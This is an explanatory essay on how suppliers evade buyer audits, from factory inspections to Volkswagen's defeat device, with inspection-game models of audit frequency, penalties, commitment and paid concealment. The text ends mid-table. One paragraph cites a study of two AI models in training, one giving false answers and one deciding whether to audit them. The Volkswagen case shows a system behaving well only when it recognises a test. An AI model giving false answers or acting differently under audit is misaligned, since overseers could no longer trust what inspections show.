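# Audits that suppliers can evade: what game theory and evidence show about inspection, from factories to AI developers

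## What supplier audits check and how suppliers evade them

A company uses supplier audits to check whether the factories, farms or workshops that make its goods meet its standards on labour, safety and the environment. The practice grew from the 1990s, after disclosures of under-age labour and other abuses at overseas factories damaged Gap, Nike, Walmart and other large companies. By 2013 auditing firms were assessing more than 50,000 factories a year, according to The New York Times' *Fast and Flawed Inspections of Factories Abroad*, and Walmart alone had commissioned over 11,500 inspections in the previous year. *Hidden Harm* (2021), a study of deception in clothing factories by the non-profit investigator Transparentem, attributes the growth to brands moving production to countries with weak labour protection and poorly funded inspectorates, and to consumers and regulators beginning to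 demand better.

An auditor spends only a day or a few days at a supplier's site. The supplier usually knows what the auditor will check and may find it cheaper to look compliant than to comply. Regulators who test cars have faced the same problem, and auditors of advanced AI developers must account for it too.

### Who takes part, who pays and what failure costs

The buyer purchases the goods and sets the standards, usually in a code of conduct. The supplier is the firm being audited. Some buyers audit suppliers with their own staff, while others hire an auditing firm such as SGS or Intertek. The standards protect workers, who are also a main source of evidence but have their own reasons to keep quiet. Several told Transparentem that after a bad report, the factory could lose its orders and they could lose their jobs.

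Regulators enforce the law rather than a buyer's code, and they have powers that private auditors lack. La Télé's *Made in Italy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Italian police searched the headquarters of eleven luxury brands, including Chanel and Bulgari, on suspicion that the brands had let subcontractors use workshops that exploited Chinese workers. A private auditor turned away by a factory can only record the refusal. The Italian authorities can also act against the buyer. They had earlier placed several brands under temporary court administration, which they lifted once the brands had improved their supply chain checks.

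The buyer does not always pay for the audit. Sedex, a membership organisation whose online platform lets a supplier share one audit with many customers, publishes the rules for a common type of audit called SMETA. Under Sedex's *Minimum Requirements* (2026), the buyer, the supplier, the site itself or anyone else with a legitimate interest may commission the audit and pay for it. Price limits what the auditor can do. In 2013 The New York Times put a one-day checklist audit at about $1,000 and a thorough five-day inspection at $5,000, so a retailer with 1,000 factories would spend $1 million on the first or $5 million on the second.

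A SMETA audit has no formal failing grade. The auditor lists each breach as a "non-conformance" in a corrective action plan, and later verifies the corrections from documents and photographs or on a second visit. Sedex attributes much falsification of records to managers' mistaken belief that the auditor will "fail" the site. Sedex is right about the protocol, but its explanation is less convincing given the supplier's position, because the buyer reads the report and may step up its oversight or end the relationship. One worker in Myanmar told Transparentem that her factory had lost orders after failing several audits.

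### What the auditor does on site

A SMETA audit opens with a meeting with senior managers and any worker representatives, and closes with another where the auditor presents the findings. In between, the auditor tours the site, reviews documents and interviews managers and workers. Auditors use several methods so that they can compare the results. For example, a time sheet that shows no Sunday work should agree with the production log and with what workers say.

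For a site of 501 to 1,000 workers, Sedex requires three eight-hour auditor-days, interviews with 42 workers and a review of 42 workers' files. The auditor reads at least three months of wage and hours records for each sampled worker, including the latest month and one from the peak season. When The New York Times investigated factory inspections, a single inspector might have spent only six to eight hours at a factory of 1,000 people. The Sedex audit is much longer, but it still checks only a small sample of a year's work.

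Many of the rules are meant to counter deception. The auditor, not the manager, chooses the route of the tour and the workers to interview, and selects the workers as late as possible so that nobody has time to coach them. Managers may not attend, watch or overhear the interviews. If the site refuses access to a room, documents or some of the workers, the auditor continues the audit and records the refusal as a separate breach. Interviews away from the factory, where workers may speak more freely, are optional.

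An auditor can also miss a violation that nobody has hidden. Before a fire killed 112 workers at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh in November 2012, an auditing firm had inspected the factory using a questionnaire that covered fire extinguishers and smoke detectors. The New York Times found that the questionnaire had no item on fire escapes or enclosed, fireproof stairways. Better questions would have fixed that problem, but evasion is harder to fix because the supplier can adapt to the new questions.

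### How much warning the supplier gets

A site knows the date of an announced audit. For a semi-announced audit, it knows the window in which the auditor will come, which must be at least three weeks long under Sedex's rules, and it may rule out about one day a week. It gets no notice of the date of an unannounced audit. Before announced and semi-announced audits, the site also gets an information pack, normally two weeks ahead, with the agenda, the documents the auditor will want and the people who should be available. The pack saves everyone time, but a dishonest manager can also use it to work out what to prepare.

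Sedex tried to abolish announced audits in 2025. Its *Updates to SMETA guidance following external consultation* (2025) reports wide support among buyers and auditors but strong opposition from suppliers, some of whom keep their personnel staff and files at another location and could not have them on site without knowing the exact day of the audit. In Sedex's webinars, 46% of participants expected the change to bring benefits such as better data, and 47% did not. Sedex kept announced audits but made semi-announced audits the default, and it now asks anyone booking an announced audit to give a reason.

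Suppliers can partly predict when an unannounced audit will happen. Sedex recommends an audit every year for high-risk sites and every two years for medium-risk sites, and it no longer treats a report as a robust assessment after 24 months. Its rules also forbid audits in the low season and require at least three months of new records before a full repeat audit. A supplier can therefore rule out much of the year without a tip-off. To prevent this, the buyer would need to schedule inspections at random, so that past intervals do not fully reveal when the next one will happen.

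### Four kinds of evasion

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2016) bases its analysis on a distinction between two kinds of costly effort by a supplier. Care is effort to prevent harm, such as maintaining the wiring or hiring enough adults to do the work. Hiding effort is effort to pass the audit without fixing the problem. It takes at least four forms, which call for different responses from the buyer.

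The simplest way to evade an audit is to behave well during the visit. A worker in Myanmar told Transparentem that she had to wear a mask against down feathers only when auditors were due, and one factory there reportedly stocked its clinic with medicine and its washrooms with soap only when auditors visited. An auditor who reports masks, soap and medicine in such a factory is right about that day, but it would be a mistake to assume the factory is like that all year. This tactic works for problems a manager can fix in a morning, such as a locked fire door, but not for a missing staircase.

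Suppliers that use concealment continue the violation during the audit but hide it from the auditors. Several workers at a spinning mill in India told Transparentem that staff locked workers under 18 in a room when auditors arrived and let them out after the auditors left. Concealment can defeat each of the auditor's methods. Terry Taylor, who studies the economics of operations at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed in a summary on Newswise to software that produces two sets of reports, hidden wastewater pipes that a tour will not reveal, and employees whom managers have coached. Double books do not prove intent, however. One Indian manufacturer whose second set of records had hidden workers' true hours from auditors told Transparentem that the second set was a safeguard against faults in the attendance system.

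A supplier can also move the work to a place that no auditor visits. The best-known case is that of the Quaker Pet Group, a New Jersey company that sold dog clothes to Walmart. The New York Times reconstructed it from a former employee's account, emails and purchase orders. In 2011 Quaker settled on a cheaper Chinese factory, Jiutai, but then doubted that Jiutai could pass Walmart's inspection. So Quaker's order forms named Ease Clever, a factory Walmart had already approved. When Walmart's inspectors were due at Ease Clever that September, Jiutai took the finished costumes there, then took them back for final adjustments and packing. Quaker shipped $2.1 million of pet outfits that month.

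Walmart learned of the arrangement only in March 2013, from a call to its ethics hotline. It confirmed the unauthorised subcontracting, while Quaker declined to comment. A sales manager at Ease Clever said that the company had lent its certification once, as a favour. Ease Clever's own audit may have been accurate, but it did not cover the building where people sewed the clothes. More time at Ease Clever might have raised suspicions, but it could not have revealed the conditions at Jiutai. *Country Road Group uncovers hidden subcontractor workshop* (Kelly, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which an employee of an Australian fashion company discovered on a routine factory visit that a supplier was secretly using an unapproved workshop with serious safety hazards.

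The last form of evasion is to recognise the test itself. The standard example is Volkswagen, although it was a manufacturer tested by a regulator rather than a supplier audited by a buyer. In 2006 its engineers began to design a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. Those in charge concluded that they could not both meet the limits and attract enough customers, so they turned to software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017). The official test ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive without moving, and followed public driving patterns. The software compared the car's behaviour with those patterns, using inputs that included steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's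 *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If the inputs matched a test, the car kept within the limits. Otherwise, it cut back its emission controls and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States. In 2014 its engineers made the software better at detecting tests by adding a check on the steering wheel angle, and the company told regulators that the update improved durability and emissions. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen kept offering innocent explanations for over 18 months. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its notice of violation in September 2015. A week later it announced that it would screen cars for such "defeat devices" in future, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen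 Violations*.

An unannounced test would not have helped the regulator here. The same cars would have passed on the same rollers with the same driving pattern, because the response to the test was built into the cars and no manager had to be warned. The researchers succeeded because they changed the content of the test. The nearest equivalent for a factory audit would be to vary what the auditor asks for as well as the date.

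Beyond these four, a supplier can try to influence the auditor. The New York Times heard of suppliers offering auditors bribes. Paying for the audit may be a subtler influence. Short, Toffel and Hugill found in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that audits record fewer violations when the supplier pays for them.

### The terms that the models use

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose best answer depends on what somebody else decides. For example, a manager may have more reason to unblock the stairwells this week if an auditor is coming, and whether the audit is worth its fee depends on what the manager would do without it.

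An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It predicts where the parties may settle, even though the result can be bad for both of them. Suppose that a buyer audits only in March, and the supplier complies in March and economises for the rest of the year. The buyer would do better to come in June, but the supplier would then comply in June instead, and the buyer would have reason to move the audit again. No fixed month is therefore an equilibrium. A mixed strategy, in which a party sets the odds of each action and lets chance pick, can be one. Even a supplier that knows the odds cannot know when the next audit will come. A semi-announced audit uses chance in a weaker way, because the supplier doesn't know the exact day but can keep its fire doors unlocked throughout a three-week audit window.

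The threat of an audit deters a supplier only if the supplier believes the stated odds. Suppose a buyer announces that it will audit a quarter of its suppliers each year, and they all comply because they fear an audit. Every audit then costs money and finds nothing, so the buyer is tempted to skip some, and suppliers who foresee this have less reason to comply. Commitment is the buyer's ability to bind itself in advance to carrying out an inspection policy, for example by hiring an auditing firm under a contract that is expensive to cancel.

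Hidden information is something the supplier knows and the buyer does not, such as the doubts Quaker's officials had about Jiutai. Hidden action is something the supplier does unobserved, such as filling in a false order form. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, treat the Quaker and Volkswagen cases as examples of both, in which a firm privately learns that it has a problem and then secretly works to hide it. They cite Levi's as a buyer that addresses both problems by ending the contract of a supplier that tries to conceal a failure and working on a solution with one that reports the failure itself.

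The detection probability, which is the chance that an audit finds a violation that exists, depends on the auditor's time and skill, but a supplier can also lower it by hiding violations well. A buyer that tracks only how many audits it conducts will not notice the drop.

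## The basic inspection game and why some violations remain

An inspection game models an inspector who chooses whether to inspect and an inspected party who chooses whether to violate the rules. For supplier audits, it predicts how often the buyer will inspect and how often the supplier will violate when each anticipates the other's choice. In the basic game, some violations remain even if every inspection detects any violation present and the penalty is four times what the supplier gains by violating. It leaves out the supplier's efforts to hide violations and treats each audit as a single decision.

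### From arms control to audits

*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces inspection games to work on arms control by Melvin Dresher in 1962 and Harold Kuhn in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor their agreements.

In Dresher's game, which von Stengel generalised in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has a fixed number of inspections for a larger number of periods. The inspected party can count the inspections and wants to violate once. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and that a missed violation gains the inspected party 1 while a caught one costs it 1. An inspector who always inspects in the same period leaves the other unguarded. The best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise in the second. The inspected party then gains one third on average, whether it violates immediately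 or waits and violates only if the inspection has been used.

Dresher's game was zero-sum. Whatever one side lost the other gained, so the inspector benefited from catching a violation. In Michael Maschler's 1966 version, a caught violation is worse for both sides than compliance, because for the inspector it means the inspection regime has failed. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification, also questions the zero-sum game, pointing out that in practice the inspected party complies in the vast majority of cases. Maschler also let the inspector announce a randomised policy and bind itself to it, which matters a great deal for buyers.

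By 2002, when Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, researchers had applied these models to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance as well as disarmament.

### Deriving the equilibrium

Suppose a violation gains the supplier 20 if the buyer misses it and costs the supplier 80 if the buyer catches it. An inspection costs the buyer 10, and a missed violation costs the buyer 200, for example in lost sales after a scandal. We assume for now that an inspection finds any violation and that finding it spares the buyer the 200 loss.

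| | Supplier complies | Supplier violates |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer inspects | Buyer −10, supplier 0 | Buyer −10, supplier −80 |
| Buyer does not inspect | Buyer 0, supplier 0 | Buyer −200, supplier +20 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the supplier complies, the buyer would rather not inspect and save the 10. If the buyer doesn't inspect, the supplier would rather violate. But then the buyer would rather inspect, and the supplier would rather comply again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side randomizes with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

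Let p be the probability that the buyer inspects. A supplier that violates expects a payoff of 20 × (1 − p) − 80 × p, which simplifies to 20 − 100p. Complying brings 0, so the two payoffs are equal when p = 0.2. If the buyer inspects less often than that, the supplier always violates, and if the buyer inspects more often, the supplier always complies.

Let q be the probability that the supplier violates. Inspecting costs the buyer 10 whether or not the supplier has violated, and not inspecting costs it 200q on average, so the two are equal when q = 0.05. At a lower violation rate, the buyer would stop inspecting, and the supplier would then violate more.

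In general, the buyer inspects with probability equal to the supplier's gain from violating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. The supplier violates with probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the buyer's loss from a missed violation. Each side's behaviour therefore depends only on the other side's payoffs.

Over 1,000 such encounters, the buyer makes 200 inspections and the supplier commits 50 violations. The buyer catches 10 of them and misses 40. It spends 2,000 on inspections and loses 8,000 to missed violations, a combined average of 10 per encounter. Of the 200 inspections, 190 find nothing wrong. If a buyer responded to this record by inspecting less, its suppliers would violate more.

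If suppliers differ slightly in what they stand to gain or lose, the 5% can be the share of suppliers that violate while the rest comply, so no manager has to choose at random.

### The paradox of penalties

Now suppose the buyer raises the supplier's loss from 80 to 180, perhaps by ending contracts instead of cutting orders. The supplier's break-even inspection rate falls from 20/100 to 20/200, so the buyer inspects with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. The violation rate stays at 5% because it depends only on the buyer's costs.

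In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis derived this result for police and speeding drivers. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather, which doesn't respond to what people do. A higher fine may slow drivers at first, but police then have less reason to patrol. As they patrol less, drivers speed up again until violations return to their original level.

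If the buyer paid compliant suppliers a bonus, it would again inspect less and face the same number of violations. Tsebelis extended the reasoning to regulated firms and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's payoffs. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection to 5 would cut the violation rate to 2.5%. Doubling the buyer's loss from a missed violation to 400, perhaps through a law making buyers liable for their suppliers' conduct, would have the same effect.

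Tsebelis had little empirical support. He relied largely on a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is not good evidence that penalties don't deter crime.

The most important objection came from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), who showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the paradox disappears when the policy-maker moves first. Even with simultaneous moves, it holds only if the choices are discrete and the changes in payoffs are small. Tsebelis had considered the order of moves and thought it made no difference, but his argument assumes that the police are free to cut back their patrols. He argued that if they chose to patrol more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less.

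If a buyer audits 15% of its suppliers each year regardless of how they behave, the size of the penalty determines whether they violate. With a penalty of 80, a violation brings a supplier 20 − 15 = 5 on average, so all of them violate. Raising the penalty to 180 lowers that average to 20 − 30 = −10, so none do.

Other critics questioned whether the inspector is free to follow its own interests. In *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, Tullock (1995) replied that the police answer to supervisors and cannot simply relax when penalties rise. The same may be true of an audit department when senior management sets its budget and targets. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using mostly UK findings and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law.

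*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, objects that the two sides' payoffs are not independent. The same is true in supply chains, where a buyer that ends a contract has to find another supplier. A harsh penalty can therefore slightly increase violations. If replacing a supplier costs the buyer 50, catching a violation costs it 60 in all, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from 5% to 6.7% because the buyer has less reason to catch violations.

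Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered the critics with two richer models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which each side has more options. Both models gave the original result. The paradox seems to apply to a buyer that decides each time whether an audit is worth its fee, and much less to one that fixes its audit rate in advance.

The two sides may also never settle at the equilibrium. Tsebelis argued that they would reach it even if they only copied whatever had worked best so far. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, studied a game of the same form between two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. They found that heavier penalties again reduced auditing at equilibrium, but that models which adjust gradually do not generally move toward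 that equilibrium. They therefore kept changing the rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. This suggests that buyers may see audit and violation rates rise and fall for years without converging.

### Audits that miss violations

Real audits miss some violations, so let d be the probability that an inspection detects one. A violating supplier gets caught with probability p × d, so its expected payoff is 20 − 100pd, and it breaks even when p = 0.2/d. If an inspection has only a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the buyer must inspect 40% of the time to have the same effect on the supplier as inspecting 20% of the time with perfect detection.

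The violation rate rises too. An inspection saves the buyer 200 only if there is a violation and the auditor finds it, so the average saving is 200qd. Setting this equal to the inspection's cost of 10 gives q = 0.05/d. At d = 0.25, the buyer inspects with probability 0.8 and the supplier violates with probability 0.2. The buyer's average cost is 40, four times what it was with perfect inspections.

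More frequent inspections can make up for weak ones only up to a point, because the buyer can't inspect more than every time. In this example, an audit that finds fewer than one violation in five (d < 0.2) doesn't deter the supplier, who gains from violating even if the buyer always inspects. The buyer may still want to pay for the audit. At d = 0.1, an inspection costs 10 and saves 20 on average when the supplier is certain to violate, so the buyer inspects every time and the supplier violates every time. The auditor would report many real violations, and the buyer could easily take these reports as a sign that the programme was working.

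Near this threshold, a heavier penalty does reduce violations. At d = 0.15, the supplier always violates if the penalty is 80. Raising the penalty to 180 lowers the threshold to 0.1, and the supplier then violates only a third of the time. This is the kind of large payoff change that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had in mind.

Auditors also raise false alarms. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) models inspections that can both miss violations and raise false alarms. False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish compliance. Suppose that an audit with d = 0.25 also wrongly penalises one compliant supplier in ten, who loses the same 80. A violator's average loss from each inspection is then 25, including the lost gain, and a compliant supplier's is 8. This difference of 17 is less than the 20 that a violation brings, so the supplier violates even if the buyer inspects every time.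 Telling auditors to be more suspicious may raise d, but with these payoffs it weakens deterrence if the false-alarm rate rises by more than 1.25 percentage points for each percentage point added to d.

These calculations treat d as a fixed property of the audit, but a supplier that can pay to lower d has another way to respond to more frequent inspections.

### What commitment is worth

Now suppose the buyer announces an inspection rate just above 0.2 and cannot change it. Inspections are again perfect. Violating brings the supplier slightly less than 0 on average, so the supplier complies. The buyer pays for an inspection about one time in five, at an average cost of about 2 instead of 10.

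Without commitment, the buyer also inspected 20% of the time, at the same cost of 2, but it lost another 8 to missed violations, which have now stopped. The supplier is no worse off, because its expected payoff is 0 in both cases. Von Stengel proves that this holds for any game with the same pattern of preferences, provided that the inspector prefers compliance to violation at the announced inspection rate.

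| Detection probability | Inspection rate | Violation rate without commitment | Buyer's cost without commitment | Buyer's cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 | about 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | about 8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 190 | 190 |

Commitment cuts the buyer's cost by four fifths if the audit is good enough to deter the supplier, and otherwise saves nothing. A heavier penalty also becomes valuable once the buyer can commit. With perfect inspections and a penalty of 180, the buyer need only announce an inspection rate just above 0.1, at a cost of about 1.

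The buyer is still tempted to skip audits once every supplier complies. With 100 suppliers, it could save about 200 a year by quietly cancelling all the audits, and the suppliers would keep complying until they noticed.

Outsiders might take a long time to notice that a buyer is auditing less than it promised. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that a random audit policy is extremely difficult to enforce because outsiders can hardly tell whether the inspector is following it. Suppose a buyer with 50 suppliers promises to audit each with probability 0.2 but makes only six audits in a year. A buyer that kept this promise would make ten on average, but would still make six or fewer about one year in ten. Pollrich adds that it may be impossible to monitor how much effort goes into an audit. A buyer could make the promised number of visits but replace five-day inspections with one-day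 checklists.

Once suppliers do find out, the model predicts that all of them will violate. At an inspection rate of 0.19, each supplier gains an average of 1 from a violation, and the buyer's average cost jumps from about 2 to about 164. Real suppliers differ in what they gain from violating, so violations would increase more gradually. Even so, a buyer that cuts inspections near the threshold risks far more than it saves.

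Several arrangements can make the promise more credible. Maschler's inspector used a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds the other side can verify. A buyer could let a third party draw the names of the suppliers to be audited and publish the number of audits. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that, for income tax, a government can do as well as if it had full commitment by handing audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. The government does worse if it keeps control of the audits and commits itself to the same totals. Unlike the government, the manager has no reason to save money when taxpayers are honest. By analogy, a buyer might do better to give its audit budget to a unit that gains nothing from cancelling visits.

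Even a firm commitment to inspect stops deterring violations once the supplier knows that no inspections are left. In von Stengel's version of Dresher's game, the inspected party complies while the inspector has at least one inspection left, then violates in each remaining period as long as it has something to gain. A buyer that promises exactly one audit a year has this problem once that year's auditor leaves, so the timing of inspections also matters.

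### Why the best audits can be random

In the inspection game, the buyer randomises inspections so that the supplier can't predict them. Random audits also emerged from research on financial contracts, which began with a different problem. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contract an investor and a firm would agree on if only the firm knew its profit and the investor could learn it only through a costly audit. This problem is called costly state verification.

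Without an audit, the firm's payment cannot depend on its profit, because the firm would always claim whichever profit led to the smallest payment. The contract must therefore set one fixed payment for all unaudited cases. Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when profit is low. It looks like ordinary debt, in which the firm either pays the agreed sum or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. Insurance with a deductible is similar, because the insurer checks the damage only when the customer files a claim.

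Under this contract the investor audits every report of low profit. Townsend then showed that a random procedure can be better for one party without being worse for the other, and called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". The supplier example shows why. Suppose each supplier reports whether it has violated, and a false report of compliance brings the same gain of 20 and risks the same penalty of 80. Auditing every clean report costs the buyer 10 per supplier, but auditing slightly more than one in five is enough to make lying unprofitable and costs about 2 per supplier.

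In later models of taxation and insurance, it is optimal under very general conditions to audit some reports at random and to reward people whose reports turn out to be true. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) studies a scheme in which the agent pays in advance, the chance of an audit depends on the payment, and an honest agent can receive a refund. A buyer could do something similar by taking a deposit of 3.33 from each supplier and paying back 20 if an audit finds compliance. At an audit rate of one in six, a compliant supplier gets its deposit back on average and a violator gains nothing, so a rate just above that is enough to deter violations. The buyer's cost falls from about 2 to about 1.7 because a violator now also risks losing the refund.

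Random audits also help when there are too few auditors. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) consider someone who divides a good among several agents and can audit only some of them. Each agent wants as much as possible, and only that agent knows how much it should get. The best scheme aims random audits at particular agents and adjusts the amounts agents receive, so that fewer of them have a reason to exaggerate. A buyer could apply the same idea by limiting the orders it gives to suppliers it cannot audit often enough.

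In Townsend's model an audit always reveals the firm's true profit, so the firm can deceive the investor only by avoiding the audit. It would gain nothing by preparing a second set of books.

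## Models in which the supplier pays to hide violations

A supplier that can pay to lower its chance of being caught has more reason to do so when audits are thorough and penalties are heavy. In models that include this option, more auditing by the buyer can make the factory more dangerous.

The idea that suppliers may pay to hide violations comes from the economics of law enforcement, which Gary Becker started in 1968. The usual argument for high fines was that raising a fine costs almost nothing, whereas inspectors are expensive. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, pointed out that offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught. Suppose inspectors catch 20% of violators, and a violator can halve that risk by spending 5. With a fine of 40, hiding would save a violator only 4 on average, so nobody hides and each violator expects to lose 8. With a fine of 100,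 hiding saves 10, so violators spend 5 on hiding and expect to pay 10 in fines. The fine is two and a half times as high, but a violator's expected loss rises only from 8 to 15, inspectors catch half as many violators, and the 5 spent on hiding is wasted.

Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. Wang and colleagues use the same logic to argue that a buyer should limit the share of a repair bill it leaves to its supplier, because the supplier will evade the audit if that share exceeds the cost of evading it.

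### Care, hiding and the audit

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, by Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor, models the choice between care and hiding with one buyer and one supplier. The buyer chooses its audit effort a, the chance that the audit would find a violation if the supplier hid nothing. The supplier chooses care r, the chance that its factory is safe, and hiding effort h, the fraction by which it cuts the auditor's chance of success. The marginal cost of each rises with its level. The buyer and the supplier choose at the same time.

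The supplier fails only if the factory is unsafe and the audit reveals it, so it passes with probability 1 − a(1 − r)(1 − h). The audit detects an unsafe factory with probability a(1 − h), which the supplier can now lower by raising h.

Let m be the supplier's margin on the order, which it loses if it fails. Let R(r) be the cost of care and H(h) the cost of hiding. The supplier's expected profit is then:

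m × [1 − a(1 − r)(1 − h)] − R(r) − H(h)

The supplier increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing R′ and H′ for the marginal costs, this gives two first-order conditions:

R′(r) = a(1 − h)m

H′(h) = a(1 − r)m

A supplier gains from care only when the audit would have exposed an unsafe factory, and gains from hiding only when it has violations to hide, so the more it does of one, the less it gains from the other. The buyer raises its audit effort until the marginal cost equals (1 − r)(1 − h) times what it saves by rejecting an unsafe supplier, which is the harm it avoids minus the profit it gives up.

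In the first condition, audits affect care only through the detection probability, a(1 − h). More audit effort raises this probability directly, at a rate of 1 − h. It also makes hiding more profitable, and the extra hiding lowers the probability at a rate of H′/H″, where H″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of hiding increases. More audit effort therefore reduces care when H′(h) exceeds (1 − h)H″(h), which Plambeck and Taylor call the backfiring condition.

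In other words, more auditing backfires when the next dollar the supplier spends on hiding would remove a larger share of the remaining detection probability than the last dollar did. If the cost of hiding is proportional to h², this happens once h exceeds one half.

### An example in which more auditing backfires

Suppose the supplier's margin is 1, hiding costs h²/2 and care costs 2r². The first-order conditions become h = a(1 − r) and r = a(1 − h)/4. Solving them for different levels of audit effort gives the following results.

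| Audit effort | Care | Hiding effort | Detection probability | Pass rate | Chance that the supplier is unsafe and passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 80% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 75% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 82% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When the buyer raises audit effort from 0.3 to 0.5, the supplier takes more care and the audit catches more of the violations that remain. Care peaks at an audit effort of about 0.54, where hiding effort reaches one half. At an audit effort of 0.8, the supplier spends 0.29 on hiding and less than 0.005 on care, and the audit finds fewer violations than it did at 0.3.

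The pass rate would mislead a buyer that used it to judge its programme. The rate falls from 80% to 75% as the factory becomes safer, then rises to 82% as the factory becomes more dangerous. At an audit effort of 1, every supplier passes even though every factory is unsafe.

The supplier takes little care throughout this example because care is expensive. Even when it takes the most care, the factory is safe only 7% of the time. The example shows which way a supplier may respond, but it can't be used to estimate how common unsafe factories are.

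### Squeezing margins, lending money and publishing failures

Both of the supplier's conditions depend on audit effort and margin only through their product, a × m. A supplier therefore responds to a higher margin as it does to a tougher audit. If tougher audits have begun to backfire, paying the supplier more also backfires, because the supplier has more to lose by failing and spends more on hiding violations.

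Cutting the supplier's margin reduces hiding and increases care. In the example with an audit effort of 0.8, reducing the margin from 1 to 0.75 lowers hiding effort from 0.76 to 0.56 and raises care from 0.048 to 0.066. The buyer could cut the margin by paying a lower price, or by insisting on higher wages without paying more for the goods, which is plainly better for workers.

This is the model's least conventional result, and it calls for caution. The supplier's failure rate in the example rises from 18% to 33%, so the buyer loses more suppliers and more workers may lose their jobs. The model also assumes that the price doesn't affect the cost of care. A factory that accepts a very low price may be able to fill the order only with unpaid overtime, in which case the low price causes the violation. Below the backfiring point, a lower margin reduces care even in the model.

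Loans can backfire for a related reason. Suppose the supplier is short of cash and can spend a total of only 0.13 on care and hiding. It is most likely to pass an audit with care of 0.067 and hiding effort of 0.5. If the buyer lends it another 0.12, hiding effort rises to 0.7 and care falls to 0.056. The supplier spends the whole loan on hiding, along with some of the money it had been spending on care. While cash is this short, more auditing doesn't change how the supplier divides its money, because the same split gives the best chance of passing at any level of audit effort.

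Paying for fire doors is different from giving the supplier a loan it can spend on anything. In the example with an audit effort of 0.8, care rises from 0.048 to 0.118 and hiding falls slightly if the buyer covers half the cost of care. Newswise's summary of an early version of the research recommended training to help suppliers organise production and reduce its cost. This advice is doubtful under the backfiring condition, because lower production costs raise the supplier's margin. Training in how to run a safe factory does not have that problem.

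Publishing audit failures also increases what a supplier loses by failing. Suppose the buyer audits with an effort of 0.5, and a published failure would cost the supplier 0.6 in orders from other customers. The supplier's loss from failing rises from 1 to 1.6, and its care drops from 0.067 to 0.048, exactly as if the buyer had instead raised its audit effort to 0.8. The same reasoning supports Sedex's decision to have no failing grade, because suppliers hide less when failure costs them less. But a supplier that was hiding little to begin with will also take less care.

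### Why a buyer might promise fewer audits

A buyer that audits too much can raise the detection probability by auditing less, but only if the supplier knows about the cut and believes it. Suppose the buyer cuts its audit effort from 0.8 to 0.5. If the supplier believes the cut, it hides less, and the detection probability rises from 0.19 to 0.27. If the buyer makes the cut secretly, the supplier still hides as if it faced the tougher audit, and the detection probability falls to 0.12.

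The 2015 working paper version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* therefore suggests that a buyer might do better by committing in advance to a low level of auditing. Commitment is also valuable in the basic inspection game, but there the buyer is tempted to skip audits it has promised, whereas in this model it is tempted to add more. Once the supplier has cut back on hiding, the same small increase in audit effort finds more than twice as many violations as it did before.

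Such a promise would be hard to justify to the public. A company that announced fewer audits after a factory fire would look negligent, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had calculated correctly or wanted to save money.

### Fines for harm and for hiding

A fine can also reduce the supplier's care by leading the buyer to audit less, even if the supplier hides almost nothing.

Plambeck and Taylor give a numerical example in which the buyer earns 2 on an order, the supplier earns 3 and harm costs the buyer 3. They then add an expected fine of 0.46 that the supplier pays the buyer for filling the order from an unsafe factory.

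| | No fine | Fine of 0.46 paid to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit effort | 0.62 | 0.38 |
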